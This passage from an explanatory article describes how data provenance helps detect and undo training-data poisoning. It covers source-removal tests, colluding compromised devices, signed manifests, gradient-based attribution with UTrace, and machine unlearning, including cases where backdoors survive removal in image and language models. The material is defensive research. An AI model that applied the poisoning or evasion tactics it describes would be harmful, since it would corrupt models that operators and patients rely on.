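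Removing the source from the training data moves the boundary to −0.20, close to where it should be. But measured accuracy falls from 82 to 78 per cent, so an operator who relied on this comparison would keep the poisoned source. Accuracy falls because the evaluation data still contain false records at x = 1. The poisoned model predicts 0 for these records, which matches the attacker's label, while the repaired model predicts 1 and is marked wrong.

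When the operator also removes the source from the evaluation data, accuracy rises from 82 to 93 per cent, and the test correctly flags the source. Without provenance, the operator would not know which evaluation records to leave out.

### How well it worked

Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with trusted data on simulated devices. In one attack, they took honest records from an artificial dataset with two classes, reversed their labels and moved their features closer to the other class. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. The table shows its average accuracy when each device supplied 50 records.

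| Devices compromised | No defence | Improved RONI | Grouping by device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With 30 per cent of devices compromised, the undefended model did no better than guessing, and the defence of grouping records by device raised its accuracy to 73 per cent. But with 10 per cent compromised, the defence made the model less accurate. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest that wrongly removing an honest device does more harm when the device has supplied many records. Their other results with 10 per cent of devices compromised fit this explanation. The defence raised accuracy from 68.4 to 80.2 per cent when each device supplied 10 records, but made almost no difference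 when each supplied 70.

The accuracy of 83.3 per cent with half the devices compromised is odd, because the defence did worse with fewer compromised devices. The results probably vary a lot between runs, even though each figure averages 20 of them. In a separate test with 100 records per device, the defence brought no improvement once half the devices were compromised. The follow-up repeated this test with the new threshold and still found an improvement with 70 per cent of devices compromised.

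With two of 12 devices compromised, the method also needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to removing all the poison. In another test, on images of the digits 0 and 4, 150 trusted records gave nearly perfect results, but that was more than the 120 records in the training set. An operator with that many trusted images could train on them alone. The researchers did not compare their method with this alternative.

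The follow-up tested the version without trusted data on the same digits. That version improved accuracy when less than a quarter of the data was false, but not when a quarter was false.

In all these experiments, compromised devices sent only false records and honest devices sent only true ones. A hacked wristband that sent 95 true readings and five false ones would be much harder to catch, because removing its data would also remove 95 useful records. The method is also designed for attacks that reduce accuracy. A backdoor would probably go unnoticed, since trusted records don't contain the attacker's hidden mark.

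### Devices that protect each other

The 2017 method assumes that compromised sources don't work together. In the follow-up, Baracaldo and colleagues show how two devices can defeat the version without trusted data. Their example again starts with 200 honest records. Device A adds 40 records at x = 5 and device B adds 40 at x = 2.5, all with the false label 0. These 80 records move the boundary from 0 to 4.54.

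When the operator tests device A, the model trained with A's records scores 89 per cent and the one trained without them scores 78 per cent. Removing A moves the boundary back towards 0, so the model contradicts B's false labels in the evaluation data, which makes A look useful. B could also place its false records just beyond the shifted boundary to make an honest device look like a source of poisoned data.

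B's records still look suspicious when the operator tests B. The researchers therefore recommend retesting every device whenever one turns out to be poisoned. For k devices, this can raise the number of tests from about k to about k², so 1,000 devices could need about a million tests instead of about 1,000. Starting with the devices whose records are closest to the shifted boundary should reduce the work.

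Removing one device at a time can also fail to reveal the source of an attack if two devices send the same poisoned data, because the remaining device keeps the model poisoned. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) showed that, in an idealised setting, methods that search for the culprit this way after an attack failed completely when just two contributors held copies of the same poisoned data.

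### When a record has several origins

In the patent application, one feature vector can contain values from several sources, and a record can have more than one origin. But the algorithms still remove whole records, which causes several problems in the monitoring service.

This test cannot check a source that contributes to every record. The laboratory supplies every potassium value, so removing its group would leave no records for training or evaluation. The test also cannot show which source is at fault if wristband 417, air sensor 93 and patient account 208 always appear together, because removing any of them removes the same records.

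When groups of records partly overlap, the operator can blame the wrong source. Suppose the service has 10,000 records from several clinics. One clinic has falsified all 1,000 of its records, and 900 of these come from patients whose wristbands run firmware 2.4. Across all clinics, 5,000 records come from wristbands with that firmware. If the operator tests firmware versions first, removing version 2.4 also removes most of the false records, and accuracy may improve. The operator may then blame the firmware and discard all 5,000 records, losing 4,100 sound ones and leaving 100 false ones in the data.

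An operator could instead remove only the suspect source's values, such as all the heart rates. This keeps the other values, but the result is harder to interpret because the model may do worse even when the removed values were faulty. For example, if every wristband reads ten beats too low, the heart rates still show which patients have a fast pulse. Testing combinations of sources could separate some overlapping causes, but 600 sources already form 179,700 pairs.

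Shared authorship causes similar difficulties with text. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that tracks who contributed to each training record as programs turn documents into training data. It was designed for people who ask developers to remove their work, but an operator could also use it to find everything from a suspect author. To set it up, the developer adds one command to the program that writes the records.

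Xue tested it on 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with 482,543 contributors. In a sample of 10,000 records, one automated account had contributed to 7,953 and a small contributor to 99. Without such a tool, a developer would have to delete all 10,000 records to remove the small contributor's work, 101 times as many as necessary. But every record from the four contributors Xue examined also had other authors, so deleting these records would remove other people's work too.

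The tool increased storage by 23 to 33 per cent in the Wikipedia tests. It slowed processing by 1 to 19 per cent, depending on the software used to prepare the data. It tracks only the link from an original source to the finished record, so it would not show which program had changed a value in between. Developers have to install it before they process the data, because it can't reconstruct unrecorded origins.

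### Signed data, software and models

Provenance data are useful only if an attacker can't change them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) describes VAMP, a Microsoft system that protects datasets, training software and finished models. It uses cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the file produces a different hash.

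1. The creator of a dataset calculates its hash and puts it in a manifest, a small file that describes the dataset.
2. The creator signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
3. The system stores the manifest or its hash in a ledger, which makes later changes visible and preserves the order of entries.
4. Before training, the model builder checks the signature and recalculates the hash. The builder does the same for the training software.
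5. After training, the builder signs a manifest for the model, with links back to the manifests of the data and software.

The creator of a large dataset can hash each part separately, so the builder can check the parts during training. One manifest can also link to several others. The monitoring service could keep signed files from the wristband maker and the laboratory and link both to the table that combines them.

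A signed manifest, like the tags on single readings, exposes changes made after signing but not values that were already false. It exposes a change even if the new value looks ordinary, which an outlier filter does not. Stokes and colleagues built the system as a web service but did not test it against poisoning attacks.

VAMP grew out of a Microsoft system for verifying photographs, video and audio. That system is part of Project Origin, an alliance of Microsoft, the BBC, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and *The New York Times*. Stokes and colleagues proposed extending media standards, such as the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), to cover machine learning.

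### Proof of origin is not proof of truth

Sensors can also sign their readings. Baracaldo and colleagues suggest using a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose tiny manufacturing differences give each chip a response that other chips cannot copy. A signature proves where a reading came from but not that it is true, and even a true reading can mislead a model.

In one example, a regulator trains a model to learn which factory emissions make a city's air worse. A factory manager releases a harmful chemical next to the factory's sensors on days when the air is otherwise very clean. The sensors correctly measure the chemical and sign their readings. The model still learns that the chemical is harmless, because high readings keep appearing on days with good air.

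These readings are all accurate, so a second sensor beside the first would confirm them. Grouping the records by factory might expose the attack, because the chemical would still be associated with bad air around the other factories. Provenance helps here by showing which records to compare.

A dataset's origin can also give clues about its quality. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI agents that look for data and use them in research. When told to check where datasets came from, the agents still used a poisoned one from a plausible-looking source in 40 per cent of runs, about 46 per cent less often than without the instructions. Telling the agents to behave like scientists did not stop them from using the poisoned data in their analyses.

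### Keeping contributors anonymous

Detailed provenance worsens the privacy problem with device records, because a wristband's location and upload times might reveal where a patient lives and when they leave home. Xue warns that someone could use detailed authorship records to target individual contributors, and recommends restricting who can search those records.

A random code for each wristband works as well as a name for the group test, provided the code stays the same. Changing the code every day would protect the patient better, but a wristband that supplied one record a day would then form 30 groups in a month instead of one, and the operator would be back to testing records one at a time.

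Xue's tool identifies authors by a hash of their name and email address, and an organisation can store the actual names and email addresses elsewhere in encrypted form. The hash gives limited protection, because anyone who already knows a person's name and email address can calculate the same hash and look for it. Including a secret key in the calculation would prevent this as long as the key stayed secret.

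Secure multi-party computation hides the records from the operator, as federated learning does. Each contributor splits its data into encoded shares and sends them to different servers, which train a model together. Rose and colleagues designed UTrace to find the responsible contributor after such a model makes a suspicious error.

UTrace compares gradients, the arrows that show how each record would change the model. If a training record z pushed the model in the direction that also produced the error e, their gradients should point in similar directions. The score of the record is

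S(z) = Σ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(e)),

where the sum runs over several saved stages of training, gₜ is the gradient at stage t and ηₜ is the size of the training step. The cosine is 1 for two arrows with the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

A contributor's score is the average of its k highest-scoring records. Suppose five of a clinic's 5,000 records are false and score 0.8, while the rest average zero. The average over all the records would be 0.0008, but with k = 5 the clinic scores 0.8. A second clinic with copies of the same false records would get the same score, so having copies at both clinics no longer hides either one.

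Rose and colleagues tested the method on ten attacks with image, text and malware data, mostly with ten contributors, one to four of them malicious. They report that it worked even when the attacker spread a small amount of poison over several contributors. The method assumes that fewer than half of the contributors are malicious and that the people who report errors are honest. A misleading error report could make an innocent clinic look responsible, and a false accusation could have legal consequences. To limit what it reveals about patients, the method discloses scores for contributors but not for individual records.

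### Undoing an attack

Once an operator has found a poisoned source, provenance records can show which models used its data. Suppose the monitoring service retrains its model every Sunday and learns that a wristband update released on 3 March lowered some heart-rate readings. If the service's manifests link each model to the data used to train it, the service can find every affected version and restore the last version trained before the update while it removes the affected readings and trains a new model.

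In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out that if an operator removes only the false records already identified, the remaining ones can restore a backdoor during retraining. Provenance lets the operator also remove records that look normal but came from the same device or software version as the identified ones. This discards some honest data and does not help if the attacker also used a source that nobody suspects.

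Retraining a large model from scratch can be very expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning methods, which are meant to remove the influence of particular records by adjusting the existing model. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on image and language models. They gave each method the complete set of poisoned records, which a real operator would rarely have. No method could undo every type of attack, even with a fairly large computing budget.

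*MUBox* (2025) also found that success depended strongly on the type of attack and its setting. On CIFAR-10, one method kept the model accurate when unlearning 2,500 images with false labels, but not when unlearning 5,000. Another method, which shrinks many of the model's parameters towards zero, gave the best balance between removing the false labels and preserving accuracy.

Xue tested whether precise records of authorship make unlearning less harmful to the rest of the model. Xue used a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained to answer questions about Wikipedia pages, and removed the contributions of three authors. Before unlearning, the model's perplexity on material it should keep was 5.0 (lower is better). With one unlearning method, perplexity rose to between 6.3 and 7.0 when Xue removed the authors' actual records, and to 7.4 or 7.5 when the same number of random records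 were removed instead. A second measure, based on the wording of the model's answers, showed no clear advantage from using the actual records.

The model also retained much of the information that unlearning was meant to remove. Given part of an answer from the removed records, it could still reconstruct the rest in 50 to 88 per cent of cases, compared with 76 per cent before unlearning. Xue suggests that the model had learned the same information from other records, or that the unlearning was too weak.

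An attacker can also increase the computation needed for removal. Some unlearning methods with a mathematical guarantee save time by adjusting the model and retraining it fully only when their errors grow too large. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld (2021) designed training records that trigger this full retraining when someone asks to remove them. An operator who had planned for a quick adjustment would then have to retrain the whole model.

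Full retraining also requires the original data. If privacy rules have forced the monitoring service to delete its older heart-rate readings, it may have too few left to train a good replacement. It would then have to use the model from before 3 March while it collects new readings, so it needs to keep old models as well as records of their origin.
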